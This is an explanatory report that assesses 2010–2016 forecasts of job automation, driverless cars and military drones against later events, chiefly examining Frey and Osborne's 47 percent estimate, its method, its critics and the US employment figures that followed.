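# Forecasts of 2010 to 2016 about job automation, driverless cars and military robots, checked against what happened

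## What was forecast, and what counts as right or wrong

Between 2010 and 2016, economists and consultants estimated how many jobs computers and robots could take over. The most famous estimate, in *The Future of Employment* by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013), put 47 percent of US employment at high risk. Carmakers, technology companies and regulators predicted when cars would drive themselves. Legislators, military planners and campaigners predicted how soon machines would replace soldiers and pilots, or warned of weapons that would choose their own targets. As of December 2026, many of the forecast dates have passed, and a 2013 forecast for "a decade or two" ahead is well over halfway through even the longer period.

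### Why so many forecasts appeared at once

Much of the new confidence came from three races for driverless vehicles that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran between 2004 and 2007. The long-term aim, according to DARPA (2014), was to replace people in dangerous operations such as supply convoys, so the races raised hopes for military robots as well as civilian cars. In March 2004 fifteen vehicles set off on a 142-mile desert course, and the best covered 7.5 miles. Eighteen months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 DARPA held the race in a mock city with moving traffic and California's driving rules, and six of eleven teams finished.

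Google continued the work with people from the winning teams. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reported that by October 2010 Google's eight cars had driven more than 140,000 miles on public roads with slight human help and more than 1,000 miles with none. The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010) reported that a trained person always sat in the driver's seat. Six years earlier, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had written that a left turn against oncoming traffic involved so many factors that it was "hard to imagine" anyone finding the rules to replicate a driver's behaviour. Frey and Osborne cited the contrast between that passage and Google's announcement as evidence that computers had moved beyond routine work.

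In 2012, a neural network (a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) won the leading contest in recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. Speech recognition and machine translation improved quickly over the next few years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote in a 2022 article that the pace often surprised even specialists, and that commentators began to count driving, reading X-rays and searching legal documents among the tasks that machines might soon take over.

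The military forecasts also drew on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Commanders there wanted aircraft that could watch a target for hours and strike quickly, and better satellite links let crews fly them from far away. The US Defense Department owned 167 uncrewed aircraft in 2002 and nearly 7,500 in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012).

### Four claims that run together

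A forecast such as "robots will take over warehouse work" can mean at least four things. It may mean that a machine will be able to do the task, whatever the price (feasibility), that machines will be used regularly outside trials (deployment), or that they will do a large share of the work (widespread use). It may also mean that the machines will change employment or, in the military case, how armies fight.

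Each claim needs different evidence. A demonstration can show that something is feasible, as the 2007 contest did for driving in a closed-off city. A machine is deployed when customers or military units rely on it. To show that machines are widespread, one needs their share of some total, and the answer depends heavily on which total is used. Around 2011, uncrewed machines made up 41 percent of US military aircraft, by the Congressional Research Service's figures. But 5,346 of them were Ravens, small reconnaissance aircraft that a soldier launches by hand, and uncrewed systems (leaving out the smallest) took only 8 percent of the money for buying military aircraft. An effect on jobs or war is harder still to show, because one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the machine.

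A forecast can be right about what a machine will be able to do and wrong about employment. Suppose that in 2013 an analyst forecast that by 2023 a machine would pick strawberries as well as a person, and that most of a region's 10,000 pickers would therefore lose their jobs. The region has 1,000 farms with ten pickers each. In 2021 a machine matches human pickers in a trial. By 2023, 40 farms use it and have halved their picking staff, which removes 200 jobs. Demand for strawberries from the other 960 farms has grown, and they employ 5 percent more pickers than before, which adds 480 jobs. The region now has 10,280 pickers. The analyst was right about feasibility, with two years to spare, and that farms would use the machine, but its use is not widespread and employment rose instead of falling.

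Employment in an occupation can hold up even when machines take over some of its work. Automation can lower prices and so raise demand. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of warehouses, where each building may need fewer people but cheaper online shopping increases the number of buildings needed. Employers can also give workers other tasks, as when software reviews documents and lawyers spend the time on something else. Work also varies within an occupation, so software that prepares tax filings may threaten some accountants and leave others unaffected. Conversely, an occupation may shrink because of self-service, offshoring or ordinary office software, all of which predate the new machines. A forecaster who attributed that decline to robots would have predicted its size correctly but misidentified its cause.

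Forecasters often slid between claims about what technology could do and claims about what would be deployed. Frey and Osborne say their estimate is of technological capability and that they make "no attempt to forecast" the future mix of occupations. Earlier in the paper, they say that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated", which is at least a claim about deployment. Scoring the two statements separately is fair and may also be informative, because *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal review of old technology forecasts, rates futurists as fairly good on feasibility, too optimistic on timing and poor on social consequences.

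### Scoring a forecast

Sorting the forecasts in this report by type helps in checking them, and meteorologists do the same with weather forecasts. WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, lists different methods for checking definite forecasts, probabilities and forecasts in words.

A forecast that names a clear event and a date is the simplest to check. It was right if the event happened by that date. If the event happened later, the error is the number of years it was late. If the event has still not happened, the error is at least the time from the named date to now. For example, if a company promised something for 2018 and has yet to deliver it, the forecast was off by at least eight years.

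A single probability between 0 and 1 can hardly be wrong, since a forecaster who gives an event a 70 percent chance expects to see it fail three times in ten. Many probabilities together are another matter. The usual measure goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For n forecasts, with pᵢ the stated probability and xᵢ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the Brier score is

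B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

A perfect Brier score is zero, and lower is better. If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each a probability of 0.9 scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, while one who gave each 0.7 scores 0.21. Someone who knew nothing and said 0.5 every time would also score 0.25, so an overconfident forecaster can do no better than one who knows nothing.

This formula can't score Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, their estimates of how likely it is that an occupation can be fully automated, because x could never be 0. Frey and Osborne write that one can judge the truth "only once an occupation is computerised, at some indeterminate point in the future", so an occupation that has not been automated may still be automated later. But one can test the order of the occupations. Frey and Osborne also call their scale "a rough timeline", on which the occupations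 with high probabilities go first, so by now machines should have taken over more of the work in those occupations than in the ones near zero.

When a forecast gives only a vague range of years, the fair deadline is the end of the range. In its 2013 *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, expected motor vehicles and people's relationship with them to change significantly "in the next ten to twenty years". That range runs from 2023 to 2033, so any verdict today is interim and depends on whether the changes so far have gone far enough for the forecast to come true without a sudden acceleration. Frey and Osborne gave their period as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Such phrases tend to become more precise as others repeat them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, retelling their 47 percent estimate, gives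 the period as 2010 to 2030.

Some forecasts have no deadline. In 2012 the Congressional Research Service reported an expectation that uncrewed aircraft would "take on every type of mission currently flown by manned aircraft". Later events could confirm that forecast, but without a deadline they could never prove it false. A forecast with a date is also hard to judge if the event is unclear. In 1949 the novelist Robert Heinlein promised space travel "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". A review of old predictions marked this as incorrect, and a reader of *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky 2022) disputed the mark. The dispute is about what Heinlein meant by space travel. He was right by 1961 if he meant a first human flight, but wrong if he meant travel for ordinary passengers.

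Targets are separate from forecasts. A forecast tries to predict the future as accurately as possible, while goals "are what you would like to have happen", according to the OTexts textbook chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals*. In 2000 the US Congress set a goal of making one-third of the military's deep-strike aircraft uncrewed within ten years, although the military had no such aircraft at the time. Missing a target reflects the difficulty of the task and the effort that went into it. It reflects on someone's judgement only if that person also said that the target would be met. Company launch dates are part prediction and part promise, and they count as forecasts where the speaker plainly expected success. A warning that something will happen unless governments act can be scored only if governments did not act.

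A forecast can be wrong about timing, by naming a date that is too early or too late, or about amount, by naming a figure that is too high or too low. The two kinds of error are easy to confuse while a technology is still spreading. For example, a forecast that driverless cars would make 10 percent of a city's trips in 2020 would be too high for that year if the true figure was 1 percent. If the share reaches 10 percent in 2030, the forecast had the right amount but was ten years too early. If the share settles at 2 percent, the amount itself was wrong. Levy and Murnane erred in the other direction, since vehicles were handling intersections in DARPA's mock city three years after the two economists had found a driverless left turn hard to imagine.

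### What "driverless" and "unmanned" mean

A scoring rule doesn't help if the terms for the forecast event change, and the terms for automated driving have changed a good deal. The common standard today is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which has six levels. SAE, an engineers' association, issued the first version in January 2014.

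| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Rides as a passenger |
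| 5 | Does the same wherever a typical human could drive | Rides as a passenger |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. "Driverless", used strictly, means Level 4 or 5 with nobody in the vehicle ready to take over. The "set conditions" matter as much as the level number. They may cover area, speed, weather and time of day, and a system can reach Level 4 under very easy ones. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have done so for decades. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, not on test results, so a prototype can count as Level 4 while a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel. Regular trips without a test driver are therefore the evidence to look for when judging deployment.

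A forecast of "Level 4" from 2013 to 2016 may refer to either SAE's scale or one that the U.S. Department of Transportation published in May 2013. The department's scale stopped at Level 4, "full self-driving", in which nobody need be available to drive at any point in the trip. The department placed Google's car at Level 3 on this scale, and later adopted SAE's six levels.

Remote control also causes confusion about what counts as automation. If a person in an office steers and brakes a car over a radio link, a human is driving, and SAE International says remote driving "is not driving automation". With remote assistance, the system still does all the driving. Suppose a car stops in front of an object in its lane, and a distant assistant sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. That car can still be Level 4. If the system needs a distant person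 to take over the driving when something fails, it is Level 3.

The military word "unmanned" is ambiguous in the same way, because it means only that nobody is aboard. The Defense Department's definition of an unmanned aircraft covers both machines that fly autonomously and machines that a pilot flies from the ground. Neither kind necessarily chooses what to attack. The Predator carried missiles over Afghanistan with nobody aboard, but a crew on the ground flew it and fired them. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft, can fly itself but carries no weapons. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so neither aircraft is one. Growth in the number of drones is therefore weak evidence about autonomous weapons. It isn't good evidence that machines have replaced people either, since a Predator needs pilots, sensor operators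 and a ground crew.

### Which forecasts, and the trouble with famous ones

This report examines forecasts that were prominent at the time in the press or in legislatures, or later in research. Each forecast's date had passed, or its horizon had partly run out, by December 2026.

Famous forecasts are not a random sample, so counting the hits and misses among those of 2010 to 2016 does not show how often forecasters in general are wrong. Reviewers of older predictions usually worry that forecasters who were right are more likely to be remembered. Karnofsky commissioned a study of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein partly because they were clearly not famous only for predicting well, and Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to keep the selection independent. The forecasts of 2010 to 2016 are probably biased the other way, towards misses, because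 most became famous before anyone could check them, and a startling number or an early date gets more attention than a cautious one.

The condition about dates also biases the results. A 2014 forecast that a machine would arrive in 2018 can already be fully tested, but a forecast of 2045 cannot, and it may yet prove much too late. A check in 2026 will therefore find a larger share of forecasts that were too early than a check in 2050 would.

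## How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 percent

Frey and Osborne calculated the 47 percent in four steps. Experts judged a small set of occupations. Frey and Osborne then took numbers describing every occupation from a government database, and used a statistical program to extend the judgements to the rest based on those numbers. Finally, they added up the employment in all occupations that scored above a cut-off. They used this method because most of the machines they had in mind were not yet in wide use, so there was no record of how those machines affected jobs.

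### From 70 judgements to 702 probabilities

The judgements drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, read descriptions of 70 occupations with a group of other machine-learning researchers. The descriptions came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and abilities in each occupation. The group gave an occupation a 1 if they thought that "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. Thirty-seven occupations got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers, paralegals and accountants. The 33 that got a 0 included surgeons, lawyers, clergy, plumbers and waiters.

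The labellers generously assumed that machines would have enough data to learn from and that employers could simplify tasks to suit the machines, as builders do when they make parts of a house in a factory instead of on site. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

To extend the labels, Frey and Osborne needed a theory of what makes a job hard to automate. They argued that, given enough data, machines could already do almost any work that did not run into one of three "bottlenecks". Robots were poor at perceiving and handling irregular objects in cluttered places (perception and manipulation). Programmers could not define what makes an idea valuable precisely enough for a computer to aim at it (creative intelligence). Computers were bad at recognising and responding to human emotions (social intelligence).

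Nine O*NET variables represent these bottlenecks, so each occupation is described by nine numbers. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and the frequency of work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creative intelligence, while social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others represent social intelligence. For most of these variables, O*NET gives the level that a job requires. For manual dexterity, its examples are screwing in a light bulb for a low level, quickly packing oranges into crates for a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery for a high level.

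The program that extended the labels is called a Gaussian process classifier. One can picture each occupation as a point in a space with nine dimensions, one for each variable. The classifier gives every point a score, f, on the assumption that occupations close together in this space should have similar scores. An occupation whose labelled neighbours mostly have a 1 gets a high score, and one surrounded by zeros gets a low score. A standard formula then turns the score into a probability:

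P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. For an occupation very different from all the labelled ones, the score returns to 0 and the probability to 0.5, because the labels hold no information about it. Ordinary logistic regression uses the same formula, but its f is a weighted sum of the nine variables, so more of a given skill always moves the probability in the same direction. The Gaussian process is more flexible and can, for instance, represent a skill that matters only when the job also demands a lot of another skill.

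Frey and Osborne tested the classifier 100 times, each time training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and comparing its output with the labels of the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the pair correctly about 89 percent of the time, against 83 percent for logistic regression and 50 percent for a coin toss. So the labels followed a pattern that the classifier could learn from the nine variables. The test can't show that the labels were right, because it compared the classifier's output only with labels from the same group of people.

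They then trained the classifier on all 70 labels and computed an automation probability for each of 702 occupations, which together held about 97 percent of US jobs. Because they allowed for mistakes in the labels, they also computed new probabilities for the 70 labelled occupations. Most stayed close to their labels, such as chief executives at 0.015 and cashiers at 0.97, but a few moved far from them. Waiters, labelled 0, received 0.94 because their nine numbers resemble those of occupations labelled 1. Surveyors and judicial law clerks, both labelled 1, received 0.38 and 0.41.

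Finally, Frey and Osborne sorted the occupations into low risk (below 0.3), medium risk, and high risk (0.7 or more) and added up 2010 employment in each group. The high-risk group held 47 percent of 138 million jobs, or about 65 million. It included most transport, office-support and factory work, and much sales and service work.

### What they claimed and what others reported

The 47 percent is an estimate of the share of jobs that machines could do within "perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne write that they make "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". That number would depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, which they did not model.

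The calculation did not produce the "decade or two" timeframe. The question to the labellers specified no date, and neither the O*NET variables nor the classifier included time. Taken literally, a label of 1 meant that the equipment of 2013 could already do the whole job, given the necessary data. Elsewhere in the paper, the phrase describes how long the bottlenecks would probably last, which may be where the timeframe came from.

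Frey and Osborne are not consistently cautious, though, and readers had some grounds for taking the 47 percent as a forecast. In the same paper, they predict a first wave of automation in which most transport, office-support and production workers are "likely to be substituted by computer capital", and they define jobs at risk as those they expect "could be automated relatively soon".

Many readers took the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses. *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a guide for policymakers from the US think tank American Action Forum, says Frey and Osborne predicted that 47 percent of US jobs "could be lost due to automation". Even academic critics made the claim stronger, as when Stephany and Lorenz, in *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021), attributed to Frey and Osborne the conclusion that half of US employment "will be automated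 within the next 20 years". According to the New Statesman, Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England adopted the method, and an architect of Finland's basic income trial cited the study. In *Behind the headline number* (2019), Coelli and Borland counted more than 4,100 academic citations of the study by August 2019. Researchers had by then applied its US probabilities to countries from Japan to South Africa.

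Replying to critics in *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not estimate how fast automation would happen. They compared it to an assessment someone might have made in 1900, when agriculture employed over 40 percent of the workforce, compared with less than 2 percent today. But *Robot-proof* (2019), from their own institute, the Oxford Martin School, says the paper made "a startling prediction". In 2020 Frey himself told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", though he insisted that a job at risk would not necessarily disappear. The 47 percent is best treated as a forecast of the share of jobs that could feasibly be automated, over a loosely defined period.

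### Why the share above a cut-off is not an expected loss

The 47 percent is easy to misread, even as a forecast of feasibility, because it counts every job in occupations above the 0.7 cut-off and none in those below it. Suppose an economy has ten occupations of equal size, each with an automation probability of 0.69. The share of jobs at high risk is zero, although we would expect about seven of the ten occupations to prove automatable. If every probability rises to 0.71, the share at high risk rises to 100 percent, while the expected number is still about seven. In Frey and Osborne's list, delivery drivers and hotel cleaners, both at 0.69, added nothing to the 47 percent, while shop assistants, at 0.92, counted in full.

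To get an expected share, one would multiply each occupation's probability by its share of employment and add up the results. The headline figure leaves this sum out, but the sizes of the three risk groups set limits to it. If every occupation sat at the bottom of its group's range, the expected share would be about 39 percent, and if every occupation sat at the top it would be about 70 percent. The cut-off therefore didn't necessarily exaggerate the risk. It measured something else, and the result depends heavily on where the cut-off lies. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share for a range of cut-offs, counting employees but not the self-employed:

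| Cut-off | Share of US jobs at or above it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% |

With the same labels and classifier, Frey and Osborne could have reported 64 percent by counting all jobs more likely than not to be automatable, or 31 percent by counting only those almost certain to be. Coelli and Borland call any choice of cut-off arbitrary. None of these figures is a share of jobs lost. Treating them as job losses means assuming that employers buy the machines and that everyone in an automatable occupation then has to leave, which Coelli and Borland think unlikely in most cases.

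### Doubts about the labels

Everything after the first step depends on the 70 labels, and Coelli and Borland think some of them are wrong. Their main example is accountants and auditors, which were labelled 1, meaning automatable. O*NET's task list for them includes interviewing workers, advising managers and designing accounting systems, and Coelli and Borland find it hard to see how anyone who had studied the list could have thought the whole job automatable. They suspect the labellers had little information about what some occupations involve. Frey and Osborne do not report how many people took part or how the group settled disagreements.

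The labellers' assumption that data would be available is also a problem. It in effect leaves someone else to collect the data, but collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland count thirteen occupations labelled 1 (automatable) that consist mainly of non-routine mental work, such as loan officers and market researchers. In twelve of the thirteen, O*NET rates "getting information" as average or above.

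Coelli and Borland also suggest that technologists tend to overrate the effects of technology. They have evidence of similar bias in other fields, such as among surgeons judging their own treatments, but none from the workshop. Frey and Osborne had argued that labelling only the clearest cases would reduce subjective bias. As American Action Forum points out, this only selects the occupations on which everyone agrees, and they could all be wrong in the same way.

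Asking other people is one way to check for such a bias. In early 2017, for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the AI researcher Walsh (2017) asked three much larger groups which of the same 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. On average, 101 robotics experts chose 29.0 occupations and 200 AI experts chose 31.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The 473 non-experts, readers of the news site The Conversation, chose 36.5, clearly more than either group of experts. Their median was 37, the same as the number of occupations that got a 1 in Oxford.

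Judged by the specialists' answers, the Oxford labels were somewhat too high, by six to eight occupations in 70, and they were closer to lay opinion. The comparison is rough, however. Walsh specified a period of two decades, while the Oxford question concerned existing equipment. The readers also came to the survey through an article that discussed Frey and Osborne's study, which may have influenced their answers. And two people can reach the same total by choosing different occupations. The survey gives little support to the view that the whole exercise was alarmist, since even the robotics experts, the most cautious of the three groups, put 41 percent of the occupations at risk.

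### Skilled hands and two humps

If dexterity is a bottleneck, jobs that need a lot of it should have low automation probabilities. The averages that Frey and Osborne report for their three risk groups fit this idea for creative and social skills but not for manual ones:

| O*NET variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
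| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |

Some of the individual ratings are odd for the same reason. People who sew by hand or repair watches scored 0.99, manicurists 0.95 and roofers 0.90. Yet Frey and Osborne wrote that robots' difficulties with perceiving and handling objects were unlikely to be fully solved within a decade or two.

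Part of the explanation is that jobs that need skilled hands tend to need less originality and persuasion, and low scores for those skills push the probability of automation up. Coelli and Borland fitted a simple logistic model to the 70 labels, with all nine variables included at once. Manual dexterity and cramped spaces made a label of 1 (automatable) less likely, as a bottleneck should, but finger dexterity and negotiation made it more likely. The problem persisted when they tried other models on the full list of occupations, and they attribute it mainly to the labels. More fundamentally, a true bottleneck should be enough by itself to prevent automation. A robot that cannot hold a needle cannot sew, even though sewing requires no persuasion. Coelli and Borland question whether the classifier can represent a rule of that kind.

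Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the clustering of the 702 probabilities near 0 and near 1. Frey and Osborne read it almost as a timetable. They expected a wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, then a "technological plateau" while engineers slowly improved robots' perception and dexterity, and later a second wave, once computers had mastered creative and social work. Coelli and Borland think the clustering is much more likely to be a by-product of the method, because a formula of this type tends to produce probabilities near 0 and 1 when it is given yes-or-no labels that are split about evenly.

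In their 2018 article, Osborne and Frey had already argued that the humps instead reflect the model's confidence, and that this confidence is justified because the model was mostly right about labels it had not seen. This is a good defence of the classifier as a predictor of labels, but it means that a probability of 0.97 is best understood as near-certainty that the Oxford group would have given the occupation a 1. How likely a machine is to be able to do the job is a separate question that depends on how good the group's judgement was.

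Stephany and Lorenz tested how much the choice of model matters. They asked 35 machine-learning experts and industry professionals in Austria whether machines would take over a significant part of the characteristic tasks in the country's 100 most common occupations within ten years. They then linked the answers to survey data on individual workers and analysed them in two ways. The first kept only the occupations on which at least three-quarters of respondents agreed and treated the answer as yes or no. The second used the share of respondents who said yes. The first gave a distribution of risk with two humps and a large high-risk group, while the second gave a single hump in the middle, with few workers at high risk.

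In their survey, about 90 percent of respondents said yes to cashiers and 63 percent to accountants. A yes-or-no label based on the majority vote would have hidden that difference by recording both as a 1. The two versions aren't perfectly comparable, because they used different sets of occupations as well as different formulas, and the yes-or-no version actually fitted its data better. But both put the broad occupational groups in much the same order. For checking the 2013 forecast, the ranking therefore appears to be more robust than the percentage at high risk.

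### From 47 percent to 9 percent

The best-known rival figure comes from *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016). They objected that machines automate tasks, not whole occupations, so rating whole occupations may overstate the risk. They used PIAAC, an OECD survey in which workers report what they do at work, to estimate how those tasks relate to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. They then calculated a probability for each worker instead of each occupation.

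A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), reports that the share of US jobs at high risk drops from 38 percent to 9 percent when the variety of tasks within occupations is taken into account. The like-for-like comparison is therefore with 38 percent, although most retellings compare the 9 percent with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. The think tank Policy Network explains the drop by saying that workers seem to specialise in different niches of their profession, which machines cannot easily fill.

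Osborne and Frey objected that the calculation used workers' sex, education and income as well as their tasks, so a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi would count as less likely to lose her job to driverless cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They also doubted that the work of truck drivers or cashiers varies enough from person to person to explain such a large gap. Where tasks do vary, they expected companies to standardise the work in order to use the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted tractors.

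Coelli and Borland, who are also critical of the 47 percent estimate, doubt that variety within occupations explains the 9 percent. The US PIAAC data group workers into only 39 broad occupational categories and cover a limited set of tasks. If one category contained two occupations of equal size, with automation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35, a model that could not tell them apart would give everyone in it about 0.65. The share of the category at high risk would then fall from half to zero, even if all the workers in each occupation did identical work. Together with Stephany and Lorenz's results, this makes it hard to accept the 9 percent as a corrected version of the 47 percent.

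The cut-off also affects the comparison with a 2018 OECD study, which put 14 percent of jobs in the countries it covered at high risk. As Osborne and Frey point out, the study gave another 32 percent a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and the median job a probability of 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.5, its headline figure would have been 46 percent, compared with 64 percent by the Oxford method. These figures are only loosely comparable because they cover different countries, but the gap between them is a good deal smaller than the gap between 14 and 47 percent.

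### Second thoughts after ten years

Besides answering criticisms, Osborne and Frey offered one piece of evidence that the classifier could do better than the experts. The experts had labelled waiters 0 and the classifier had disagreed. The two wrote that a restaurant chain called Eatsa opened in 2016 with no waiters. This is thin support, because one chain can show that a certain kind of restaurant can manage without waiters, but not that machines can do everything a waiter does elsewhere.

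Frey and Osborne reassessed their forecast more fully after the release of ChatGPT. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), they ask whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon be able to do, and partly concede that they had. They accept that computers can now handle many online social tasks, and creative work that recombines existing ideas. In 2013 they had classed both as bottlenecks to automation, and had given writers and software developers a low risk of automation. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre workers to disappear.

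Frey and Osborne kept the rest of their theory. They still expected people to do work that depends on face-to-face relationships, truly new ideas or manual tasks in disorderly places, and they expected these bottlenecks to hold "for the foreseeable future" unless there were major breakthroughs. One of their reasons, the harm that mistakes can do, had played little part in the original paper. An invented reference in an essay does limited harm, whereas a driverless car that misreads the road can kill someone, so they expected automation to come later where mistakes can do serious harm. Judging by the systems of 2023, they also doubted that larger models alone would extend automation much further.

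In the same article, Frey and Osborne criticise economists who measure a job's exposure by the fraction of its tasks that machines can do. They point out that lamplighters disappeared once substations could switch on whole streets of electric lights, although nobody had built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. A list of present tasks can therefore make a job look safer than it is. The Oxford labels were also based on such lists, although the labellers tried to allow for changes in how the work is organised.

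## What happened to the jobs rated at high risk

Employment figures show that the jobs Frey and Osborne rated at high risk have not disappeared so far, but that, with some qualifications, they have done worse than other jobs. The figures are much weaker evidence on whether machines could do the work, which is what Frey and Osborne set out to estimate. That question is still largely open.

### How fast the jobs would have had to go

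ITIF's *Oops*, a post in which a US think tank set out to debunk Frey and Osborne's study, gives the popular reading of the 47 percent: technology would probably eliminate that share of US jobs over the next 20 years. Taken at its word, that forecast implies a pace. If 47 percent of jobs go in twenty years, 53 percent remain, and at a steady rate of decline the share remaining after ten years is the square root of 0.53:

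loss per decade = 1 − √0.53 ≈ 0.27, or 27 percent

That is about 3 percent a year. By 2025, twelve years after the study appeared, 32 percent of jobs should have gone.

US employment rose by 17 percent between May 2013 and May 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2014) gives 132.6 million employees for the first date, and the latest release, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), gives 155.5 million for the second. If employment had instead fallen steadily toward the level in the popular forecast, it would have been about 91 million by May 2025. For that forecast to come true by 2033, the end of Frey and Osborne's "decade or two", employment would have to fall by more than 9 percent a year for eight years.

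One could object that this is a caricature, because people who lose a job to a machine usually find another. In a milder version of the popular reading, the high-risk occupations vanish while others grow enough to replace the lost jobs. Testing that version requires employment figures for the high-risk occupations themselves, not total employment. If those occupations lost the same number of jobs every year from 2013 and reached zero in 2033, they would have lost a quarter of their jobs by 2018 and 60 percent by 2025.

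Coelli and Borland found that by 2018, employment in the occupations Frey and Osborne rated at high risk had grown by about 7 percent, rather than falling by a quarter. Some of that growth came from personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with everyday tasks. The number of aides nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million. Without them, employment in the high-risk group would still have grown by roughly 6 percent.

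The popular reading therefore predicted far more job loss than has occurred. If the horizon was ten years, the forecast had already failed by 2023. A twenty-year horizon has not yet ended, but the forecast could now come true only through a collapse in employment without precedent in these figures.

### Whether the riskier occupations did worse

Testing Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations by risk is fairer to them than testing the popular reading of their forecast. If their "rough timeline" was right, employment in the high-risk occupations should have fallen relative to employment in the low-risk ones, even if nearly all of the occupations were growing.

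Coelli and Borland's test has the widest coverage. For 701 of the 702 occupations, they compared the automation probability with the change in employment between 2013 and 2018. They weighted the occupations by size, so cashiers counted for more than watch repairers. Wages, trade and consumer demand also affect employment, so Coelli and Borland tested only whether the probabilities helped explain the changes, not whether the two matched.

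High-risk occupations grew by 7.4 percent and the rest by 10.9 percent. A gap this large would occur about one time in seven even if there were no real difference. The full range of probabilities gives a clearer result than the cut-off at 0.7, which discards information. Occupations with a probability near 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less than those near 0, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the probabilities accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation between occupations, so they would have been little help in predicting how a particular occupation would fare.

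Coelli and Borland also asked whether the probabilities were any better than a classification economists already had. In 2003, David Autor, Levy and Murnane had sorted work by whether it is routine, meaning that it follows rules a programmer can write down, and by whether it is mental or manual. Under this classification, routine mental work (mostly office and sales jobs) grew by a little over 1 percent between 2013 and 2018, while factory and transport work, service work and professional work each grew by 11 or 12 percent.

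When Coelli and Borland allowed for these groups, the gap linked to Frey and Osborne's probabilities shrank from 6.6 points to 2.7, which could easily be chance. When they instead used an index of how routine each occupation's tasks are, the gap was 1.6 points. When they allowed for the groups over the longer period from 2010 to 2018, occupations with high probabilities did very slightly better than the others. The margins of error are wide enough that a real effect of several points is possible, so it is fairer to say that there was no detectable improvement than that there was none.

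The two classifications overlap a good deal. Frey and Osborne put 81 percent of routine mental employment at high risk and 12 percent of non-routine mental employment, so both approaches predicted that office and sales jobs would lag behind professional ones. They differ most over service work. Frey and Osborne put about half of non-routine manual employment, which includes food service, cleaning and personal care, at high risk. They had argued that older frameworks seemed inadequate for technology that was moving beyond routine tasks. Employment in the first five years did not support that argument, because service jobs grew about as fast as professional ones.

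Frey and Osborne's theory of bottlenecks did somewhat better than the probabilities they derived from it. If the need for dexterity or for work in cramped spaces makes jobs harder to automate, jobs with little of either should decline first. Coelli and Borland found that the third of employment with the least need for them grew about 6 points less than the middle third, as the theory predicts. The probabilities imply the opposite, since they tend to be higher for jobs that need dexterity. But the third with the greatest need grew no faster than the middle third, and Coelli and Borland consider the evidence inconclusive.

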